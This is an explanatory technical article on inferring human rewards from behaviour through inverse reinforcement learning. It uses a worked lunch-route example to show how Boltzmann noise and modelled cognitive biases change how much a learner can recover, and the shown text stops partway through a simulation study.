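# When human irrationality helps or hurts reward inference

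## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Reward inference is the task of estimating what a person wants from what the person does. These wants are represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The system that does the estimating, called the learner, starts from some account of how people act on their rewards and works backwards from their actions. The main form of the task is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes a known reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real-world application they know of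 is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

People misjudge odds, neglect the future and make mistakes. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a learner with a correct model of certain biases can learn more about what a person wants than it could if that person were perfectly rational, even though one would expect irrationality to obscure the evidence. A learner with the wrong model can end up worse off than if it had observed nothing.

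### A small decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a formal description of someone making a sequence of choices. For example, a person leaving the office for lunch can go to a kiosk or cross a bridge. A sandwich at the kiosk gives a reward of 1, and the person then returns to the desk. Crossing the bridge gives no immediate reward and leads to the far bank, where the only option is to walk on to a restaurant, eat a meal with reward θ and return to the desk. Every further step at the desk gives a reward of 0.

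The door, the far bank and the desk are states, and the things the person can do in them are actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and action; here every outcome is certain. The discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of waiting, which is a tenth when γ = 0.9. The reward parameter θ is the unknown number that the learner tries to infer.

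A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following it. The value of a single action, usually written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The kiosk has a Q of 1 and the bridge has a Q of 0.9 × θ. Suppose θ can only be 0 or 2. The bridge's Q is then either 0 or 1.8, so a person who always takes the better action goes to the kiosk when θ is 0 and over the bridge when θ is 2.

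### From reward to policy

Chan and colleagues call the step from wants to behaviour a planner, a function d that maps a reward parameter θ to the policy d(θ) that the person follows. A planner is rational if it returns a policy of the highest possible value for every θ, and irrational otherwise. They treat a bias as a property of the planner, not of θ. Two people with different wants can therefore follow the same policy. One may choose the kiosk because they dislike the restaurant, and another because they give little weight to anything two steps away.

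The planner that researchers use most often for imperfect people is the Boltzmann-rational one:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open in state s. Better actions are likelier, and a mistake is likelier when it costs little. The rationality constant β sets how rare mistakes are. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the person in effect tosses a coin at the office door, whatever θ is. As β grows, the odds in favour of the better action grow as exp(β × the gap in value), and the policy approaches perfect rationality. With β = 1, the person crosses the bridge 69 per cent of the time if θ = 2 and 27 per cent of the time if θ = 0. With β = 10 those figures become more than 99.9 per cent and less than 0.01 per cent.

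The formula does not require the person to make mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the same kind of rule in two ways. In the economists' derivation, the person always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a private shock that an observer cannot see, such as a craving or a long queue. These shocks are drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. In the machine-learning derivation, the person gets a bonus for acting unpredictably instead of experiencing shocks. Kang proves that the two accounts give identical policies when their scales match, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

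Versions of the rule differ in how they calculate Q. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the name Boltzmann-rational only for the version that calculates Q assuming optimal behaviour from the next step on. Kang's version includes randomness in later choices when calculating Q. Both versions give the same numbers for the lunch problem because it contains only one real choice.

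### One update by hand

Suppose the learner knows that β = 1 and starts with a prior probability of one half on each value of θ. It then observes the person crossing the bridge. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that θ, and divides by the total:

- for θ = 2: 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345
- for θ = 0: 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135

The total is 0.48, so the probability of θ = 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.345 / 0.48, or about 0.72. If the person crosses again the next day, the same calculation raises it to 0.87.

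Log loss measures how good such a result is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward, so lower is better. Before any observation it is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. After one crossing it falls to 0.33 if θ is 2, but rises to 1.27 if θ is 0 and the crossing was a slip. Since a single observation can mislead, Chan and colleagues average over the possible rewards and the behaviour each would produce. For one lunch that average is 0.60, modestly better than the 0.69 before any observation.

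When the learner assumes the correct planner, its log loss averaged over the prior can never exceed the prior's own log loss. Assuming an incorrect planner can push the loss higher, and log loss penalises confident errors heavily. For example, a learner that gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9.

### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

A system could instead imitate the person without inferring a reward. After observing enough lunches, it would have an accurate estimate of the policy, crossing 69 per cent of the time when θ = 2, without estimating what the person wants. But imitation can fail when the environment changes. Suppose repairs begin on the bridge, and half the time a warden turns walkers back too late to eat anywhere. This changes the transition function but not what the person wants. The imitator still crosses 69 per cent of the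 time. A learner that knows θ = 2 can work out that the bridge is now worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, slightly less than the kiosk, and predict that the person will cross about 48 per cent of the time. A perfectly rational person would stop crossing altogether.

Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Economists reached the same point by studying government policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas's 1976 critique that people change how they make decisions when the rules they face change, so a pattern fitted to old decisions predicts new ones poorly. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with so little variation that past data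 could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what car owners wanted and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Watch the person for long enough and the frequencies of the actions reveal the policy. They do not reveal the reward, because different rewards can lead to the same policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable. (A quantity is identifiable if the demonstrator's policy determines it; the demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the learner observes.)

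The simplest ambiguity is that adding the same constant to every reward changes no choices. Adding 5 to every reward, including the reward for each step at the desk, raises the value of every course of action by 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. This holds only because all courses of action last equally long. If rewards were counted only until the end of lunch, adding 5 per step would favour the bridge, which takes two steps, over the kiosk, which takes one.

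Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change what a rational person does, because the better action is still better. It does make a Boltzmann-rational person more consistent, because larger gaps between rewards lead to fewer mistakes. A learner can therefore infer the scale of the rewards from that person's behaviour if it knows the rationality parameter β. Without β, it can't distinguish a sandwich worth 1 and a meal worth 2 with β = 1 from the same items worth 10 and 20 with β = 0.1, because both produce exactly the same policy.

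Potential shaping is the ambiguity that takes most getting used to. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. The person collects the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Along any path these payments cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does next. Let Φ be 1 on the far bank and 0 elsewhere, with θ = 2. Crossing the bridge now brings 0.9 and the meal brings 2 − 1 = 1, so the bridge is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, just as before. Someone who cares only for the food and someone who enjoys the crossing and likes the food half as much will have the same policy. A constant shift is the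 special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

Cao and colleagues show by counting why there is exactly this much freedom. With n states and k actions in each, a reward that depends on state and action consists of n × k numbers. A policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, which is the potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces this freedom to the choice rule, which depends only on differences in value between actions, so raising all the values in a state by the same amount has no effect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces.

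Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β, the only other change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward fixed. Optimal behaviour narrows down the reward much less. A perfectly rational person who crosses the bridge shows only that θ is above 1.11. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

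The leftover ambiguity is harmless for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators as long as the environment stays the same, because, as Skalse and Abate show, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank policies in the same order. It can do harm when the environment changes, and handling such changes is the reason to infer a reward in the first place. In the example of the person who enjoys the crossing, the repairs are such a change. If the 0.9 is for setting out, the person gets it even when the warden turns them back, and the bridge is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, more than the kiosk. If it is for reaching the far bank, the bridge is worth 0.9, less than the kiosk. Everyone who set out before the repairs got across, so no amount of data from that time could distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where the transitions differ, the old data put essentially no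 constraint on the learned reward.

Observing behaviour under varied conditions can narrow down the reward when more data from the same conditions cannot. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that further experiments can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can remove because it comes from the way rewards are represented.

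### The demonstrator and the human model

So far the learner has known the planner, but in practice it has to assume one, and this assumption is its human model. Skalse and Abate write g for the function that turns the true reward R* into the behaviour the learner observes, and f for the learner's model of that function. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). If f and g are the same, the ambiguities above are the only source of error. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and R_H may be a different reward altogether. For example, someone with θ = 2 who discounts by 0.4 a step instead of 0.9 values the bridge at 0.8 and mostly eats at the kiosk. A learner that assumes 0.9 will attribute this to the person's food preferences.

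| | Right human model | Wrong human model |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational demonstrator** | The person always takes the best action, and the learner assumes so. | The person always takes the best action, but the learner allows for a bias that is not there. |
| **Biased demonstrator** | The person is short-sighted, for example, and the learner assumes that same short-sightedness. | The person is short-sighted, and the learner assumes perfect rationality or random slips. |

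A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator belongs in the lower row because their mistakes reduce the value they obtain. The rows differ in the person and the columns in the human model, and the designer of a learner can usually change only the model. Chan and colleagues initially expected the top left cell to be the best of the four. Testing this requires comparing it with the cell directly below, because a comparison with the bottom right changes both the person and the model, and either could explain a poor result there.

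## Why perfectly rational behaviour can hide the reward

The lunch problem shows why the top left cell need not be the best. A perfectly rational person crosses the bridge every day whether the meal's value θ is 2 or 20, so the learner can't tell which it is, however many lunches it observes. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 ends up at the kiosk 31 per cent of the time if θ = 2 and almost never if θ = 20, so a learner can infer θ from how often they make this mistake.

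Behaviour is evidence about a reward only if a different reward would have led to different behaviour. Rational planning removes many of these differences. As Cao and colleagues point out, a rational person typically uses a single action in each state, and that action doesn't vary smoothly with the reward. It stays the same over a range of rewards and then switches. With k actions in each of n states, there are only kⁿ policies that choose one action per state, but infinitely many possible rewards, so many rewards must share a policy.

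Early methods handled this with a tie-breaking rule. Rawat and Rust recount that Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a margin. For someone who crosses every day, the margin is widest at the largest θ the learner considers, so the estimate comes from the rule rather than from the person.

### Measuring what a policy reveals

Chan and colleagues measure the informativeness of a planner by the mutual information between the reward parameter and the policy. The definition starts from entropy, written H(θ), which is the learner's uncertainty about θ. If the learner considers N values equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N bits, so four equally likely rewards give 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the policy removes:

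I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ)).

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the learner knows the whole policy d(θ). If four equally likely rewards lead to four different policies, no uncertainty remains and the policy conveys all 2 bits. If two of the rewards lead to one policy and the other two lead to another, the policy conveys 1 bit. If all four lead to the same policy, it conveys 0 bits.

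If a learner has the correct human model, its average log loss equals its remaining uncertainty about the reward, apart from the units (one bit is 0.69 on the natural-log scale). Mutual information is therefore the most by which any inference method can reduce average log loss relative to the prior.

A person who always takes the same action in the same state has only kⁿ possible policies, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. Their policy can therefore convey at most n × log₂ k bits about the reward, however many rewards are possible. With one state and two actions, the limit is one bit.

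### Two proofs

Chan and colleagues first prove that a rational person's behaviour can reveal nothing about the reward in an environment where some irrational person's behaviour reveals everything. In every state, one action gives a reward of θ and the others give 0, where θ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to kⁿ. Since θ is always positive, the rational person always takes the rewarded action. Their policy is the same for every θ, so the mutual information between the policy and the reward is 0.

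Suppose the kⁿ possible policies are numbered, and a person follows policy number θ. Each reward then has its own policy, so the learner can infer θ from the behaviour, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of n × log₂ k bits. With two states and two actions, for example, a person with θ = 3 might take the rewarded action in only one state. This person is irrational, because only one of the four policies, taking that action in both states, earns the most reward.

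The proof establishes that the planner that earns the most reward and the planner that reveals the most about the reward can be as far apart as the definitions allow. But nobody behaves like the second planner, which gives up reward to use its actions as a code that the learner must know.

A second proof replaces the code with Boltzmann-rationality, which researchers already use as a model of real people. There is one state and there are two actions, one paying θ and the other paying 0. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the future is worth the same either way and drops out of the comparison. The probability of taking the paying action is

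p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)).

The probability p of taking the paying action always rises with θ, so each reward produces a different policy. A learner that knows p and β can solve for the reward, θ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. This works for any number of possible rewards and any positive β. The one-bit ceiling does not apply, because p can take any value between one half and 1. A rational person, by contrast, takes the paying action every time, which reveals nothing about θ.

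### Four possible rewards

Suppose θ is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and β = 1. The rational person conveys 0 of the 2 bits. For the Boltzmann-rational person, Bayes' rule gives these figures:

| θ | Chance of the paying action | Expected slips in 100 choices | Learner's probability after one paying choice | Learner's probability after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
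| 2 | 0.88 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

With unlimited observations, the learner knows exactly how likely the agent is to choose the rewarding action, and so knows θ. But a single choice conveys only about 0.07 bits on average, and most of that comes from slips, when the agent fails to choose the rewarding action. Slips make up about 11 per cent of choices. One slip reduces the learner's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.48, while one rewarding choice reduces it only to 1.99.

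At that rate the learner needs at least 30 choices to gather 2 bits, and in practice many more. Even after 100 choices, there is about a 30 per cent chance that a person with θ = 3 has slipped three times or fewer, in which case the learner assigns a higher probability to θ = 4 than to θ = 3.

The proof also holds for β = 10, but there a person with θ = 1 makes a mistake about once in 22,000 choices, and a person with θ = 2 about once in 485 million. At β = 0, the person chooses at random whatever θ is. The noise therefore helps a learner with limited data only when it is moderate. The theorem leaves this out because it assumes that the learner knows the whole policy.

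The lunch problem with θ equal to 0 or 2 is a case where rationality wins. One lunch with a rational person settles the question and conveys the full bit. One lunch with a Boltzmann-rational person at β = 1 conveys 0.13 bits. Both proofs are existence results. They construct environments in which rational behaviour is uninformative, and they leave open how common such environments are. (Chan and colleagues' simulations look for the same effect in environments that nobody designed to produce it.)

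### What the learner has to know about the mistakes

The same effect appears when people compare outcomes instead of acting. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less ambiguity about the reward than comparisons with no noise. Comparisons without errors show only the order of the outcomes, while error rates also show how far apart they are in reward.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example where this makes it impossible to identify the right action. A risky action leads to a win or to a loss of 10 with equal probability, and a safe action pays 0. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. A judge who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons cannot show which action is right. A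 Boltzmann-rational judge with β = 1 would make errors that distinguish the two cases, wrongly preferring the safe result to the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9 and once in 60,000 if it is worth 11.

The same paper proves that even errorless comparisons reveal the right action if the judge ranks decisions by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best decision available. Such a judge prefers the risky action when the win is worth 11, even if that action happened to end in the loss.

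Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Even with the right form, the learner needs β to fix the scale of the rewards. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a version of this problem in people who compare options without giving them full attention. There, attention multiplies the difference in reward, much as β does, so a split near 50–50 may mean that the options have similar rewards or that the person paid little attention. The information in each comparison grows with the square of this multiplier, so halving a person's attention leaves a quarter of the information.

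Without any assumption about the noise, the learner can't even be sure that θ is positive. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a person who chooses x over y more than half the time but values y more on average. They slightly favour x on most occasions and strongly favour y on a few. Economists who assume symmetric noise would wrongly infer that this person values x more on average.

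Alós-Ferrer and colleagues get around this problem by using response times, because people decide faster when one option is much better. If the choices of y came from strong preferences, they should be quick. Let p be the share of choices that go to x. If, at every time t, the fraction of y-choices already made is no more than p / (1 − p) times the fraction of x-choices made by then, x is worth at least as much as y, whatever the shape of the noise. This shows which option the person prefers, but not by how much.

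A learner can also do without a noise model if it has a limit on how much reward a person's mistakes lose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an optimal expert observed alongside a weaker one. If the optimal expert takes the first of two actions, its reward must be at least as high as the second's. If the weaker expert takes the second and is known to lose at most ξ by doing so, the gap between the two rewards is also at most ξ. In the four-reward example, a person who takes the worthless action and is known to lose no more than 2.5 by it must have a θ of 1 or 2. The weaker expert is useful only if they behave differently from the optimal one and are known to do nearly as well.

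Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) remove the optimal expert in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their learner has an upper limit on each demonstrator's losses and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it. They prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards.

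They also construct data on which this method leaves almost no error, while a learner that gives each demonstrator a rationality constant keeps an error of fixed size. So a learner can get information from imperfect behaviour without a formula for noise, but it does need some true statement about the mistakes. If a limit is set too low, Kim and colleagues' learner may throw out the true reward.

### When the hidden number matters

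In the one-state example, the 2 bits have no practical use, because anyone acting on the person's behalf should take the action with reward θ whether θ is 1 or 4. Changing the environment wouldn't make the bits useful either, as long as the only possible rewards are θ and 0. Rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 4 and 0 only in scale, and Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a rational person's choices, even between gambles, don't depend on scale in any environment.

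In a further proof, Chan and colleagues use a third possible reward, which gives θ something to be compared with. There are two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Reaching s₁ always gives a reward of θ. Reaching s₂ gives 0 if the person took a₁ and −1 if they took a₂. At first a₁ always leads to s₁ and a₂ always leads to s₂, so the person is choosing between θ and −1. A rational person always takes a₁, which reveals nothing about θ, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person takes a₂ at a rate that depends on θ, so their choices reveal it completely.

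Then the transitions change. Now a₁ leads to s₂ and pays 0 for certain, while a₂ is a gamble that leads to s₁ with probability 2 / (2i + 1) and otherwise to s₂. Here i is a whole number that sets the odds. The expected reward of the gamble is

(2θ − 2i + 1) / (2i + 1),

which is positive if θ is i or more and negative if θ is i − 1 or less. There is one such environment for each possible θ, and a learner that has to choose correctly in all of them needs to know θ exactly.

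Take i = 3 and the four rewards from before. The gamble gives θ with probability 2/7 and −1 with probability 5/7, so its expected value is 1/7 if θ = 3 and −1/7 if θ = 2. A learner that has only watched the rational person still considers all four rewards equally likely. Its average θ is 2.5, so the gamble's expected value is 0 and the learner has no reason to take or refuse it. A learner that has watched the Boltzmann-rational person for long enough can identify θ and choose correctly.

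### Choosing the environment

The altered environments also show how to learn from a rational person. If they are offered the gamble with i = 3, they take it when θ is 3 or 4 and refuse when it is 1 or 2. A second gamble then identifies the exact value, using i = 4 if they accepted the first and i = 2 if they refused. These two choices reveal all 2 bits, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person in the four-reward example had to make at least 30 choices. The rational person's behaviour was uninformative before because nothing in the original environment depended on the exact value of θ.

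Amin and Singh turn this idea into a general procedure for a learner that can set the transitions freely. The learner first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. It then pairs the states and lets the person either stay in a state or move to its partner. Each environment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates.

The learner then changes the best and worst states so that the person can't leave them after entering. In every other state, the person can either stay or take a gamble between the best and the worst. If they stay, the learner improves the odds of the gamble; if they gamble, it worsens them. The odds at which the person is indifferent give the reward of that state on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Since the learner can adjust the odds for all states in the same environment, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm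 of d / ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, the learner needs about 27 environments.

The procedure assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the learner sees their whole policy in each environment. It also needs control that no experimenter has, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. In 2016 they therefore simulated a weaker learner that could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They measured error as the largest mistake about any square's reward. With a single maze, the lowest error across the many mazes and settings tried was more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it could, the error was 0.27. With 25 random mazes it was 0.97 at best, a level the learner reached after 16 chosen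 mazes.

A learner may be able to make good decisions in a new environment without recovering the whole reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in environments whose transitions differ enough can guarantee this.

Choosing environments can also help a learner that models the human as Boltzmann-rational. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives an example with three goals and several squares of lava. In a fixed maze, an expert keeps walking to the nearest goal, so the demonstrations show almost nothing about the other two. The paper's learner instead picks each new maze to be one where its current knowledge of the reward would serve it worst. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava.

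## Simulated people with known biases

The two proofs leave open whether biases make behaviour more informative in problems that weren't designed to show this effect. Testing that requires people whose true rewards are known, and there are no such people. Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, explains that watching real people does not reveal their rewards because any behaviour can come from a want, a bias or a mixture of the two. Psychologists get around this by making assumptions about what people want, for example that students in an experiment are trying to earn as many dollars as they can.

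Chan and colleagues simulated the people instead. They picked a reward and a bias, computed the resulting policy, generated behaviour from it and checked how much probability a learner then gave to that reward. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used simulation for the same reason. Simulation also allows a clean comparison, because the reward and the environment can stay fixed while only the planner changes. The drawback is that the biases are formulas, which Chan and colleagues based on ideas from psychology but did not fit to anybody's behaviour.

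The 2019 version, *Irrationality can help reward inference*, introduced this approach. The 2020 version, *The impacts of known and unknown demonstrator irrationality on reward inference*, devoted more space to the harm caused by a wrong model of the human.

### The equation that the biases alter

Value iteration is a standard way to compute a rational person's policy. It gives every state a value of 0 and then applies the Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, over and over:

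Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of Qᵢ(s, a).

To value an action, the update adds the reward for reaching each possible next state s′ to the discounted value of s′, then averages these sums using the transition probabilities P. It then keeps the value of the best action. In the lunch problem with θ = 2, the first update gives the far bank a value of 2 and the office door a value of 1, because from the door only the kiosk gives an immediate reward. The second update takes into account the meal across the bridge, which raises the door's value to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Further updates change nothing. In larger problems the values approach their final levels gradually, and Chan and colleagues stopped once no state's value changed by as much as 0.001.

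Each bias replaces one part of this update. The simulated person computes values with the altered update and acts on them, while the environment does not change.

To add risk to the lunch problem, suppose the warden on the bridge now turns back one walker in five, by which time it is too late to eat anywhere. Taking the bridge is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × θ = 0.72θ to a rational person, who takes it if θ is above 1.39.

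### A softer maximum

A Boltzmann-rational person replaces the maximum with a weighted average:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = Σ exp(β Qᵢ(s, a)) Qᵢ(s, a) / Σ exp(β Qᵢ(s, a)),

where both sums run over the actions. The weights are the probabilities with which the person will take each action, so the value of a state allows for the person's own mistakes there. With θ = 2 and β = 1, the bridge is worth 1.44 and the kiosk 1. The person crosses 61 per cent of the time, and standing at the door is worth 1.27 to them. As β grows the average approaches the maximum, 1.44, and at β = 0 it is the plain mean of the two options, 1.22.

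This person also avoids places where a later slip would lose a lot of reward, because the value of those places already accounts for that loss. Giles and Chan use the same kind of planner and point out that more than one policy can satisfy the equation for a given β.

### Distorted odds

Two biases leave the maximum alone and change what the person believes about the transitions. People often overestimate how far they control chance events, which psychologists call the illusion of control. Chan and colleagues model it by raising every transition probability to a power n and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

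Pₙ(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ.

When n = 1, the person's beliefs are accurate. When n is above 1, likely outcomes seem even more likely to the person, and as n grows without limit, the person acts as if each action had one certain result. When n is below 1, the outcomes seem closer to equally likely, and as n approaches 0, the person treats every possible outcome as equally likely. At the bridge, the real chance of getting across is 80 per cent. A person with n = 2 believes it is 94 per cent, while a person with n = 0.1 believes it is 53 per cent and crosses only if θ is above 2.08.

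Optimism makes the distortion depend on how good each outcome is:

P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) exp(ω [R(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]).

A positive ω makes the person overestimate the chance of good outcomes, a negative ω (pessimism) makes them overestimate the chance of bad ones, and ω = 0 gives accurate beliefs. At the extremes, the person is certain that the best or worst outcome will follow. The values inside the exponential come from the person's earlier updates, so optimism or pessimism about distant events also affects beliefs about the next step.

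A pessimistic person with ω = −1 and θ = 2 puts the chance of getting across at 40 per cent, values the bridge at 0.72 and goes to the kiosk. A better restaurant doesn't change their choice, because the more they stand to lose, the surer they are that the warden will stop them. The perceived value of the bridge never rises above about 0.72, whatever θ is, so this person never crosses and a learner finds out nothing about the meal.

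### Transformed rewards and best moments

Prospect bias changes the rewards. The name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which losses weigh more than gains of the same size and each extra unit matters less than the one before. The person replaces a reward r by

- log(1 + r) if r is positive or zero
- −c log(1 − r) if r is negative.

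A reward of 4 then counts for only 2.3 times as much as a reward of 1. The constant c sets the weight of losses. A person with c = 0 ignores losses, and one with a very large c cares about little else. No value of c makes the person rational, because the logarithm compresses gains even at c = 1.

The extremal planner alters how rewards add up over time. Studies of memory suggest that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. In place of a sum, the person uses

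Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) max[R(s, a, s′), (1 − α) R(s, a, s′) + α Vᵢ(s′)].

At α = 1, the value of a plan is the expected size of its single best reward, so two meals worth 2 each are no better than one, and a long wait doesn't lower the plan's value. At α = 0, both terms inside the bracket equal the immediate reward, so the person is greedy, considering only the next step.

### Altered discounting

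Myopia takes two forms. The person may use a discount factor lower than the task's own γ, down to 0, where they consider only the immediate reward. Or they may stop planning after h updates and so ignore any reward more than h steps away. They consider only the kiosk's sandwich when h = 1, but h = 2 also lets them consider the meal across the bridge, which is enough for them to behave rationally in this small problem.

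Hyperbolic discounting is subtler. Many people discount steeply between today and tomorrow but hardly at all between two days a year off. Chan and colleagues borrow a version of the update from Alexander and Brown, who worked on learning models of the brain:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + Vᵢ(s′)] / [1 + k Vᵢ(s′)].

If a reward of 2 comes after n steps with no reward, repeating this update gives it a value of 2 / (1 + 2kn). With k = 0.1, the first step of waiting reduces the value by 17 per cent, and the tenth reduces the remaining value by about 7 per cent. Setting k = 0 removes discounting, while a large k makes patience almost impossible. With k = 1, the bridge is worth 0.8 × θ / (1 + θ), which is less than the sandwich for any meal.

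### The biases side by side

Suppose the learner considers four equally likely meals, θ = 1, 2, 3 or 4, and can watch as many lunches as it likes. Working through the formulas above gives these results, in bits out of a possible 2:

| Planner | Setting | When the person crosses | Information about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | | θ is 2, 3 or 4 | 0.81 |
| Boltzmann | β = 1 | sometimes for every θ, more often for higher θ | 2 |
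| Illusion of control | n = 10 | θ is 2, 3 or 4 | 0.81 |
| Illusion of control | n = 0.1 | θ is 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Optimism | ω = 3.16 | θ is 2, 3 or 4 | 0.81 |
| Pessimism | ω = −1 | never | 0 |
| Prospect | any c | θ is 2, 3 or 4 | 0.81 |
| Extremal | α = 1 | θ is 2, 3 or 4 | 0.81 |
| Extremal | α = 0.5 | θ is 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Lower discount factor | γ = 0.5 | θ is 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Short horizon | h = 1 | never | 0 |
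| Hyperbolic | k = 0.1 | θ is 2, 3 or 4 | 0.81 |
| Hyperbolic | k = 1 | never | 0 |

Everyone here except the Boltzmann-rational person makes the same choice at every lunch, so with only one decision, a bias of this kind can only move the value of θ at which the person switches from the kiosk to the bridge. Whether that helps depends on which rewards the learner is trying to tell apart. A switch at 1.39 separates one meal from the other three, while a switch at 2.08 splits the four evenly, which gives the learner more information. But if the learner only had to distinguish θ = 1 from θ = 2, the rational person's choice would show which was correct, and the choice of the person with n = 0.1 would not, because that person would eat at the kiosk in both cases.

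### Twenty random problems

In a problem with many states, a bias moves many switching points, some to more useful places and some to less useful ones, so its overall effect is hard to predict. Chan and colleagues randomly generated 20 decision problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward parameters. For each planner and setting, they simulated trajectories (runs of states and actions) of 3, 15 and 30 steps.

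The learner knew the type of bias and its exact setting. It computed the policy that such a person would follow under each of the 64 rewards and applied Bayes' rule exactly to all of them. Because neither the human model nor the inference introduced error, a poor score can only mean that the behaviour carried little information about the reward.

If all 64 rewards are equally likely beforehand, the learner needs 6 bits of information to identify the right one and starts with a log loss of 4.16. Each choice between two actions conveys at most 1 bit, so 3 steps can supply at most half of the information needed, whoever the demonstrator is. Fifteen steps could in principle supply all of it. Ten states with 2 actions each allow 1,024 policies, enough for each of the 64 rewards to have its own, so the number of policies doesn't limit the rational person here the way it did in the one-state proof.

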